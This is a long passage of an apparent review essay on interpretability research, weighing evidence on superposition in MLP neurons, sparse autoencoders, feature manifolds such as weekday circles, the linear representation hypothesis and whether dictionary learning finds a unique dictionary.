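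These experiments are good evidence that neurons can serve as units of analysis without a dictionary, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron could help with verb agreement in these experiments, do something unrelated in a chemistry textbook, and still belong to a small circuit for verbs. The descriptions were also loose. The Dallas group includes a neuron whose description is mainly about Houston, and the group that favours "Austin" includes one for words ending in "un".

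### Cammarata rereads the old evidence

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the premise that neurons are tangled. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the evidence that made superposition popular. He describes the essay as informal and its claim as a working hypothesis.

The essay returns to InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers in the field favoured. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in it in which a car detector appeared to feed into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car across the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata later looked again and found that no later neuron reads the combination. If nothing recovers the car from the dog neurons, the network has not stored it there in any useful sense. Cammarata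 never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

One famous neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

Reinterpreting two examples removes some evidence for superposition but doesn't show that it is absent. The retraining experiments are stronger evidence against it. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network was too small, changing the architecture at the same size should not have helped so much.

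He also trained versions that differed 300-fold in size. On the superposition account, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated things with the same neuron. Instead, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Latents also become more specific when researchers enlarge a dictionary, as the San Francisco latents did in Claude 3 Sonnet. But researchers choose the size of a dictionary, while the number of neurons is a property of the network they are studying.

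An image classifier is a convenient case, though, because it sorts pictures into a limited set of categories and so has far fewer things to distinguish than a language model does.

Cammarata's main explanation of apparent polysemanticity in language models is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but following it through training shows that "diy" connects them.

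In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be negative as well as positive. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and counts them separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of them also do related minor jobs. About 7% divide their work between two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

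Cammarata warns against taking these percentages as precise. They depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

Counting poles separately also makes the estimate easier to reconcile with superposition. If a neuron's positive side responds to one thing and its negative side to something unrelated, the audit counts two clean poles. In the toy model of superposition, two unrelated features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension are the mildest form of superposition. A model could therefore score 100% on this measure and still have up to twice as many features as neurons.

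The first reactions were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Cammarata, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

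Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Someone might know what every neuron responds to and still have little idea how a million of them together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that some people have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. It was fair in October to call the essay only a hunch, but Goodfire published more systematic results three weeks later.

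### Sparse activations and accurate descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

The team first removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts on every token, leaving 320 out of 4,096. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058, making the correct token about 6% less likely on average. That is a small effect for removing so many activations. If the model spread each feature thinly across many neurons, we would expect removing the weak activations to raise the loss more.

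A neuron could still fire strongly on two unrelated things and pass this test. The team therefore traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouped its activations by function. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron was mainly related to Colorado but had a rare second function involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

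Older work called a neuron polysemantic if the texts that activated it had unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) still describes many neurons this way, and blames vague descriptions on the habit of giving each neuron only one. The Goodfire team instead treats similarity of meaning as secondary to the neuron's role in the computation, because responses can look unrelated until one understands what the network does with them. The risk is that a sufficiently inventive researcher can find a common purpose behind almost any two responses.

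A good way to check a description of a neuron is to use it to predict when the neuron fires. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a judge model then used the descriptions to guess whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the alternatives were random passages. If a description says that a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, it is easy to tell those from random ones. A passage about Utah would better test whether the description is exact.

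In a harder test, the team disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with those the judge predicted from the description alone. On text where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Either result would be unlikely if the descriptions missed what the neurons do.

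The result may still depend on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters points out that interpretability must work in unfamiliar situations if it is to warn of dangerous behaviour. The blogger suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to break a model's safety rules, and random patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt.

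### What neurons write

A neuron's activation shows when it responds, and its fixed output vector shows what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on the output. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An older automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

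They read the output vectors with the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates which words a vector inside the model makes the model more likely to output. It does this by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes at a given layer affect what follows.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. If neurons held features in superposition, one neuron could belong to the representations of two unrelated features. Its output vector would then probably be a blend of the outputs for each feature, so the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. The low figure suggests that unrelated features seldom share a neuron in this way.

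The J-lens limits the finding because it shows concepts the model is ready to put into words, so it could miss a contribution to grammar or to internal bookkeeping that no word expresses. It is also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions corrupt the average, and they offer a version that discards many of them.

In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested whether readable neurons are useful. They picked neurons by what activates them and what they output, with no training or labels. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, so anyone justifying that compute now has to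 compare the dictionary with neurons, which need no extra training.

### How many neurons are at work?

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how few neurons could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

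In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
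| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These counts show that much work would remain even if every neuron were perfectly readable, though they don't measure whether a given neuron represents one feature or several. No one could follow an explanation of a single token made up of 286,000 descriptions, however clear each one was. Arora and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale, writing that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

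Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. That is still a large number for one layer. The largest model's stream has 5,376 dimensions, and by the rough estimate given earlier for a model with a million features, a stream that wide could hold only about fifty equally strong, unrelated features before interference became as large as the signal. The 4,600 neurons therefore can't all be adding separate features of similar strength. Most must be making small contributions, or many must be writing parts of the same feature.

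Dictionaries could still be useful. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token at one layer. That figure isn't directly comparable to the neuron counts, because the dictionaries' reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance, while the neuron counts come from a test that removes neurons throughout the model and keeps the loss nearly unchanged. But if groups of neurons regularly write the same thing together, a latent that represents the whole group could be a more convenient unit than any single neuron in it.

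inneratom-ai also questions how far results from a mixture-of-experts model apply elsewhere. In two such models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to them. When the study sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The sorting therefore seems to do much of the work in those models. The study has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. It did find that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule if one counts the shared expert, which Goodfire had left untouched. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

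### More facts than neurons

Language models know more facts than they have neurons. This is a common argument for superposition in neurons, but it fails if a model can recall a specific fact by combining a few broad neurons, without a separate neuron for each fact. Twenty neurons for broad concepts form 190 pairs. A neuron for Texas and a neuron for state capitals can together favour "Austin", although neither stores that fact by itself. The Transformer Circuits Thread calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition.

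Shone and Dunlap report something close to this in real models. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact was not stored in any one of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which is weaker evidence of superposition than if they had represented unrelated concepts.

The capacity of an MLP block also depends on more than its number of neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the block as an associative memory, which returns a stored answer when it receives the right cue, and shows how to write facts into its weights without training. The number of parameters needed to store $F$ facts this way grows in proportion to $F\log F$, which is the best possible rate. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has more than 12,000 weights, so a block built this way could hold many more facts than it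 has neurons. The paper proves that a block can store facts this way, but a trained model might do it differently.

Computing more functions than there are neurons is different from storing facts in superposition. The toy experiment with absolute values suggested that small networks can do it, but a later toy model turned out to be misleading. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, because its loss was lower than one would expect if it computed only 50. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, this advantage arose because the model's noisy residual stream mixed its inputs, and the mixing leaked into the training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. This removes one apparent example of computation in superposition, but it does not show that trained language models never do it.

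### What is left for sparse autoencoders

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile much of this evidence. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer near its capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that the stream has a greater need for compression because everything one layer passes to another goes through it. The burden of correcting errors from superposed neurons would also probably outweigh the benefit, in Linsefors's view. Finally, a Goodfire method that breaks up a model's weights yielded fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

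The interference argument fits how neurons work. If features overlap in the stream, every reading of a feature contains some noise. A neuron that detects one feature can remove most of that noise by firing only above a threshold. A neuron that detects several features can't do this as well, because a weak reading of one may be hard to tell from noise in another. Neurons that detect a single feature would then be what allows the model to use a stream with many overlapping features.

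This argument is about what a sensible design would look like, and nobody has yet measured the number of features in a real residual stream. But it agrees with the counting argument from Llama 3.1 8B and does not conflict with the neuron results of autumn 2026. Premise 1 remains plausible for the residual stream, but it looks doubtful for MLP neurons in current language models, at least in the strong form in which most neurons carry unrelated features.

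The consequences for a sparse autoencoder therefore depend on which activations it is trained on. The dictionary for the one-layer transformer was trained on neuron activations, and the main argument for it was that its latents were much more readable than the neurons. That comparison used one small model from 2023. For a current model, researchers would have to show that the latents improve on neurons that people can already read. Arora and colleagues ask that every new dictionary method include this comparison.

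A dictionary for the residual stream is easier to defend, because the stream has no neurons of its own. The natural alternative is to describe the stream as the sum of everything the neurons and attention blocks have written to it. The neuron part of this sum has no reconstruction error, and if the neurons are readable, most of its terms already have a description. However, the full sum may have hundreds of thousands of terms in a large model, and the attention part remains unexplained because attention blocks have no MLP neurons.

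A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream would replace that long sum with a few dozen or a few hundred latents, which would also cover whatever attention has contributed. But those latents would be more than a convenient summary only if they corresponded to directions that later layers read.

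## Is a feature a single direction?

Each latent writes a single direction, so a dictionary can match a model's features one for one only if every feature is also a single direction. Premise 2 is that they all are. Whether this is true depends on how we interpret it, because people have used "linear representation hypothesis" for claims of very different strength.

### What linearity requires

Under the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features correspond to directions and their vectors add up. In a short Anthropic note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?*, Chris Olah (2024) acknowledges that this combines two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thinks the second is the one that matters.

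A linear representation has two requirements. Composition as addition means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that when a feature is stronger or more certain, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

A feature can meet both requirements and still need more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as

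$$a\,(\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the angle $\theta$ says which day it is, and $a$ says how strongly the text indicates it. Doubling $a$ doubles the length and leaves the day alone, and the model can add the result to anything else it represents. Each day is a ray from the origin, and the whole circle shrinks to a point as $a$ falls to zero. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to features like this with little change, whereas a failure of the two requirements would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

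Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes a much stronger view, in which everything a model computes with is a direction and each direction has a meaning that a person can understand by itself. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suspects that few researchers would defend this hypothesis outright, but points out that any plan to list all the features and check whether each is safe depends on it.

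Some of Smith's objections concern meaning. A program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step, and the counter is important even though it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Other objections concern whether a direction exists at all. A chess program could use many small circuits to move knights correctly, with no vector that represents the rule. In a later review, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". These objections are reasons to doubt the hypothesis in general, but finding features that a single direction can't represent requires looking inside networks.

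### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known examples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its space splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A location splits into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A dog-breed feature splits into one part per breed, since the breeds exclude each other. A circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because fixing the horizontal one leaves only one or two possible values for the vertical one, and both are nonzero at most points.

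The team searched using sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model, they found a group in which the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and another in which the months did the same.

The researchers tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire vector from a prompt about the other day, so the circle carries nearly all the information the model uses from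 that token. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would get, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

One could still object that the circle is just seven ordinary features whose directions happen to form a ring. Olah thinks you can probably always describe it that way, but that a single feature is the more natural reading if the space between the points means something, for example if midnight on Tuesday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in Mistral 7B and found that "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than plain "Monday" did, and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that moving Llama 3.1 8B's activation vectors gradually from one day to the next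 changed its predictions smoothly. They also found curves or curved surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours. They call all these shapes manifolds.

So if premise 2 means that every feature is one-dimensional, it is false for some features. It is harder to say how many. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and found few other shapes they could interpret. They don't know whether their method missed some or few exist.

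### Why a model might bend a number

When Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens of varying length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the model represents this count as a position on a low-dimensional curve rather than as a distance along a single direction, even though a single direction would seem to suit a plain number. Families of latents divide the curve among them. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

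A curve could help a neuron detect a specific count. If the character counts lie along a straight line, the neuron's input can only rise or only fall as the count grows, so with one threshold it can detect "more than 40 characters" but not "about 40". If the counts lie on a curve, the neuron's weights can point towards one part of it, so that the neuron fires only there.

### What a dictionary does to a circle

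Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and suppose a TopK autoencoder with $k=1$ has $n$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Each point activates the latent nearest to it. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the latent's activation is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. Averaged over the circle, the explained variance is

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

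| Latents | Arc on which each fires | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 81.8% |
| 7 | 51° | 93.6% |
| 12 | 30° | 97.7% |
| 24 | 15° | 99.4% |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number removes it. With 24 latents, the explained variance is nearly perfect even though each latent covers one short arc and none represents the whole circle, so this metric doesn't reveal that the circle has been split up.

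Four latents at right angles could reconstruct every point on the circle exactly if two were allowed to fire at once. But training for sparsity discourages this solution, because it doubles the number of active latents and their activations add up to 1.27 on average, compared with about 1 when a single nearby latent fires. Training therefore favors using more latents for the circle than the circle has dimensions.

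This works fairly well for the days of the week, because seven latents in the right places could each be named after a day, although the names wouldn't show that Monday is next to Tuesday. For a continuous quantity such as a character count, the autoencoder has to set the boundaries between arcs itself, and a larger dictionary may just produce more of them.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and examined only those that explained at least 85% of the variance. Every manifold needed many more latents than it has dimensions, and the latents had overlapping, partly redundant roles. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others that fired on years with the same last digit. The researchers had hoped to find what they call capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold,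 as the four latents at right angles do for the circle.

They also trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known shapes. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four latents fired at a time. With fewer, they split the shapes among unrelated latents, and with more, they added redundant ones. Tuning an autoencoder may therefore let it capture a given manifold, but a language model contains manifolds of many sizes, so one setting is unlikely to suit them all.

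### When length carries the meaning

Circles are compatible with linearity in Olah's sense. The clearest counterexample to that kind of linearity is in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), by Csordás, Manning and colleagues. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running state, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

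The smallest networks use the same directions at every position and mark the position by the length of the vector, rather than reserving a separate part of the state for each position, as one would expect. In simplified form, the state after reading "a b" is $a + 0.1\,b$, and after "b a" it is $b+0.1\,a$. The network outputs the token with the largest vector, subtracts that vector, and continues with the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

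To compare explanations, they left each network unchanged and trained edits meant to replace one token in its memory with another. The first kind of edit assumed that each position had its own linear subspace (a flat part of the space, such as a plane). The second assumed that each pair of neighbouring tokens had one. The third changed the token's vector at a scale set by the token's position. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced exactly the intended sequence.

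| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion representation violates the assumption that scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity, since shrinking the vector for "a" moves the token to a later position instead of making it fainter. A sparse autoencoder trained on these states could find the right 30 directions, but its users could still mistake a weak activation for a weak presence of the token. A JumpReLU threshold might remove the later tokens altogether.

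It is doubtful how far this carries over to language models. The larger networks learned separate subspaces. An onion representation also works only if the network reads its memory in a fixed order, and a transformer often needs to look up one feature without the others. Csordás and colleagues, who did not test any transformers, reply that a language model may be under similar pressure to compress because it fits an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream.

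The last column of the table also shows that scaling by position works 94% of the time in the largest network, even though that network stores positions in separate subspaces. An intervention can evidently succeed without matching how the network stores information.

### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) added evidence from ordinary language models, using steering vectors trained by gradient descent. In one experiment, a single direction steers towards four different tasks at four different lengths, and each length produces only its own task. If length meant intensity, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour. In the other experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards a third, unrelated task, which looks like a failure of composition as addition.

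Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, grants that linear probes and additive steering often work well and that some directions may be truly linear, but concludes that people working on safety should not count on linearity.

These experiments test more than how a model represents things, though. Olah's requirements concern how features make up an activation vector, and the effect of steering also depends on what the later layers do with it. A model can satisfy both requirements and still behave as Hewitt's did. Suppose four features have perpendicular directions $u_1$ to $u_4$, each of length 1. Neuron $i$ reads feature $i$ and fires when the reading exceeds $i$. If several neurons fire, the model performs the task with the highest number. A stronger feature 1 never leads to anything but task 1, just as it should. Now add

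$$\alpha\,(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)$$

All four readings equal $\alpha$, so the model performs task 1 at $\alpha=1.5$, task 2 at 2.5, task 3 at 3.5 and task 4 at 4.5. Adding two vectors can also trigger a task that neither triggers alone. The vector $1.5u_1+2u_3$ triggers task 1, and $2.5u_2+2u_3$ triggers task 2, but their sum has a reading of 4 for feature 3, which is enough to trigger task 3.

Hewitt's results therefore show that steering with a direction at one length and observing the effect is not enough to establish what the direction means. They don't refute linearity in the activation vectors that models produce on their own.

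Hewitt expects critics to call the trained vectors unnatural, and challenges them to define "natural" in a way that excludes these examples. They could call a vector natural if ordinary text sometimes moves the model's activations that far in that direction. One test would be to collect passages that reach each of the four lengths along Hewitt's direction and check whether they relate to the four tasks. If they did, the idea that scaling a vector changes only a feature's intensity would be false even for the model's own activations, and the objection would fail.

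Defenders who raise this objection weaken their own case, because it also applies to many of the steering successes that have long counted as evidence for linear representations. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, for example, pushed a latent far beyond its normal range. The post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* mentions several recent works that criticise additive steering in general for changing the length of activation vectors so much that they leave the normal range.

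A direct comparison of steering vectors with latents also found little agreement. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma 2 model. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Steering vectors may work without using the model's own representation of the concept, or the latents may not match that representation. Either way, a vector that steers well is weak evidence for a latent with the same label.

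### Reading latents in groups

Engels and colleagues think their circles are consistent with both linearity and dictionary learning, because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace that a probe or a group of latents can find. To test this, they edited the day in the plane that their weekday latents had identified in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. This gave the new answer a lead of 2.01 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next tokens, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained on labelled days in the same layer. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the plane from the latents still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe gave almost none.

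The difficulty is knowing which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues group them by the similarity of their directions, which can work for a ring because each latent resembles its neighbours, and so a chain of similar latents leads all the way round. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity failed to separate latents for colours, days and temperatures. They had more success with an Ising model, which physicists invented to describe magnets. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and to −1 if not, and gives each pattern of activity the probability

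$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, so $J_{ij}$ measures only whether two latents tend to fire together (positive) or exclude each other (negative). Both are signs of a shared manifold. Exclusion is a sign because latents that cover different arcs of one circle will rarely fire on the same token.

Bhalla and colleagues used this method, without labels, to recover groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. This supports using the dictionary as a search tool. It gives less support to the view that latents are the model's true units, because the unit is now the group, and the autoencoder doesn't identify the groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure "a workaround, not a solution",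 because many latents take part in several manifolds and blur the pattern.

### Every design assumes a geometry

Another reply is to change the autoencoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each type of autoencoder suits features of a certain shape. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK autoencoder, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents, which allows more flexible boundaries, but $k$ is the same for every input, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

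They checked this on artificial data in which each concept was a cloud of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms when a flat boundary could separate a concept from the rest, but at most 0.5 when no flat boundary could. In another test, the clouds had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK could explain 80% of a cloud's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cloud's number of dimensions.

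Their own design, SpaDE, compares each activation vector with a set of learned points and activates the latents whose points are nearest. The number of active latents can vary, but their activations always add up to 1. SpaDE got a perfect score on both kinds of concept in the boundary test. It also had the most specific latents for object classes in an image model.

But SpaDE's own geometry fits badly with the idea that features combine by addition. Suppose one latent rebuilds "red" and another rebuilds "square". Because the activations must add up to 1, the two together can rebuild a red square only at half strength, so SpaDE needs a further latent for the combination. Three colours and three shapes would then need nine latents, where six directions would do. Smith uses the same example to show how a dictionary can memorise combinations and miss the parts. Hindupur and colleagues say they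 concentrated on concepts that exclude each other, where this problem doesn't arise, but in a language model's residual stream many features are active on every token.

Grouping the latents or redesigning the autoencoder doesn't determine where the arcs on a circle should begin. Rotating all twelve latents in the earlier example by ten degrees makes each fire on a different arc but leaves the explained variance at 97.7%.

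## Is there one true dictionary, and do different training runs find it?

For activation vectors on a circle, many dictionaries fit equally well. Under premise 3, this is not the normal situation, and only one dictionary should fit if features have their own directions and only a few are active at once. If that is right, and training finds this dictionary as premise 4 requires, then autoencoders trained on the same vectors should learn the same dictionary. Researchers can test this without knowing the true features.

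### When a sparse code is unique

It is easiest to start with the case in which someone already knows the dictionary. Let $y=Aa$ be an activation vector, where the $m$ columns of $A$ are the feature directions and the list $a$, called the code, gives the strength of each feature. At most $K$ entries of the code are active, meaning that they are not zero. If two codes $a$ and $a'$ produce the same vector, then

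$$A(a-a')=0$$

and $a-a'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. So if any $2K$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, the two codes must be identical.

The three directions in the triangle meet this condition for one active feature but not for two. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, their sum is exactly $-W_3$, so a code with only feature 3 active, at strength −1, fits just as well. Only the rule that strengths can't be negative excludes it. In 4,096 dimensions, randomly chosen directions almost surely meet the condition for up to 2,048 active features. But with a little noise, directions that nearly cancel are about as bad as directions that cancel exactly, so theorists usually also require a safety margin.

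Learning the dictionary and the codes together is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same condition is enough if the data include enough vectors for every combination of $K$ features. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the vectors with at most $K$ active entries must then match the original, apart from the order and length of its directions.

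The case of $K=2$ shows roughly why. Vectors with features 1 and 2 active fill a plane, and vectors with features 1 and 3 active fill another. Another dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so it can reproduce every vector in a plane only if one of its pairs spans that plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1, and with more work one can show that the other dictionary must have a direction along that line.

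One version of the proof requires $(K+1)\binom{m}{K}$ random vectors, which is about $10^{101}$ for 16,384 features with 32 active, while researchers train on billions. The proof shows that this many vectors are enough, not that this many are necessary, so real training may need far fewer. Still, the theorem can't guarantee that a particular dictionary is the right one.

### What a cheap encoder misses

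Even if only one code fits, an autoencoder may not find it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as an amortised solution to sparse coding, meaning that its encoder quickly estimates the code instead of searching for it. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best sparse codes.

The usual encoder multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each entry. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder must have an amortisation gap if there are fewer dimensions than features and it has to handle every code with up to $K\ge2$ active features. This is true even when compressed sensing guarantees that a search would find the right code.

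Suppose that in the triangle at most two features are active at once and strengths can't be negative. Feature 1 is then active everywhere in the plane except in the 120-degree wedge between $W_2$ and $W_3$. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a straight line, and no straight line can separate that wedge from the rest of the plane, so no choice of weights and bias makes a latent fire exactly when feature 1 is active.

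The theorem covers all possible codes, so an encoder might still do well on the ones that occur in practice. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding matched the true codes more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder did, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one. The second result matters more for premise 4 because it suggests that bad codes during training lead to bad directions.

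They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2. An encoder with an extra hidden layer produced latents with a median description score of 0.83 out of 1, compared with about 0.6 for the standard encoder. They could not explain why the hidden layer helped so much. Full sparse coding did no better than the standard encoder, probably because they had not tuned it well. A better description score does not show that a latent is closer to one of the model's own features.

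### The same data with a different seed

The loss of a sparse autoencoder has many local optima, so its random starting weights can affect where training ends up. To measure this effect, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of the small model Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in random seed.

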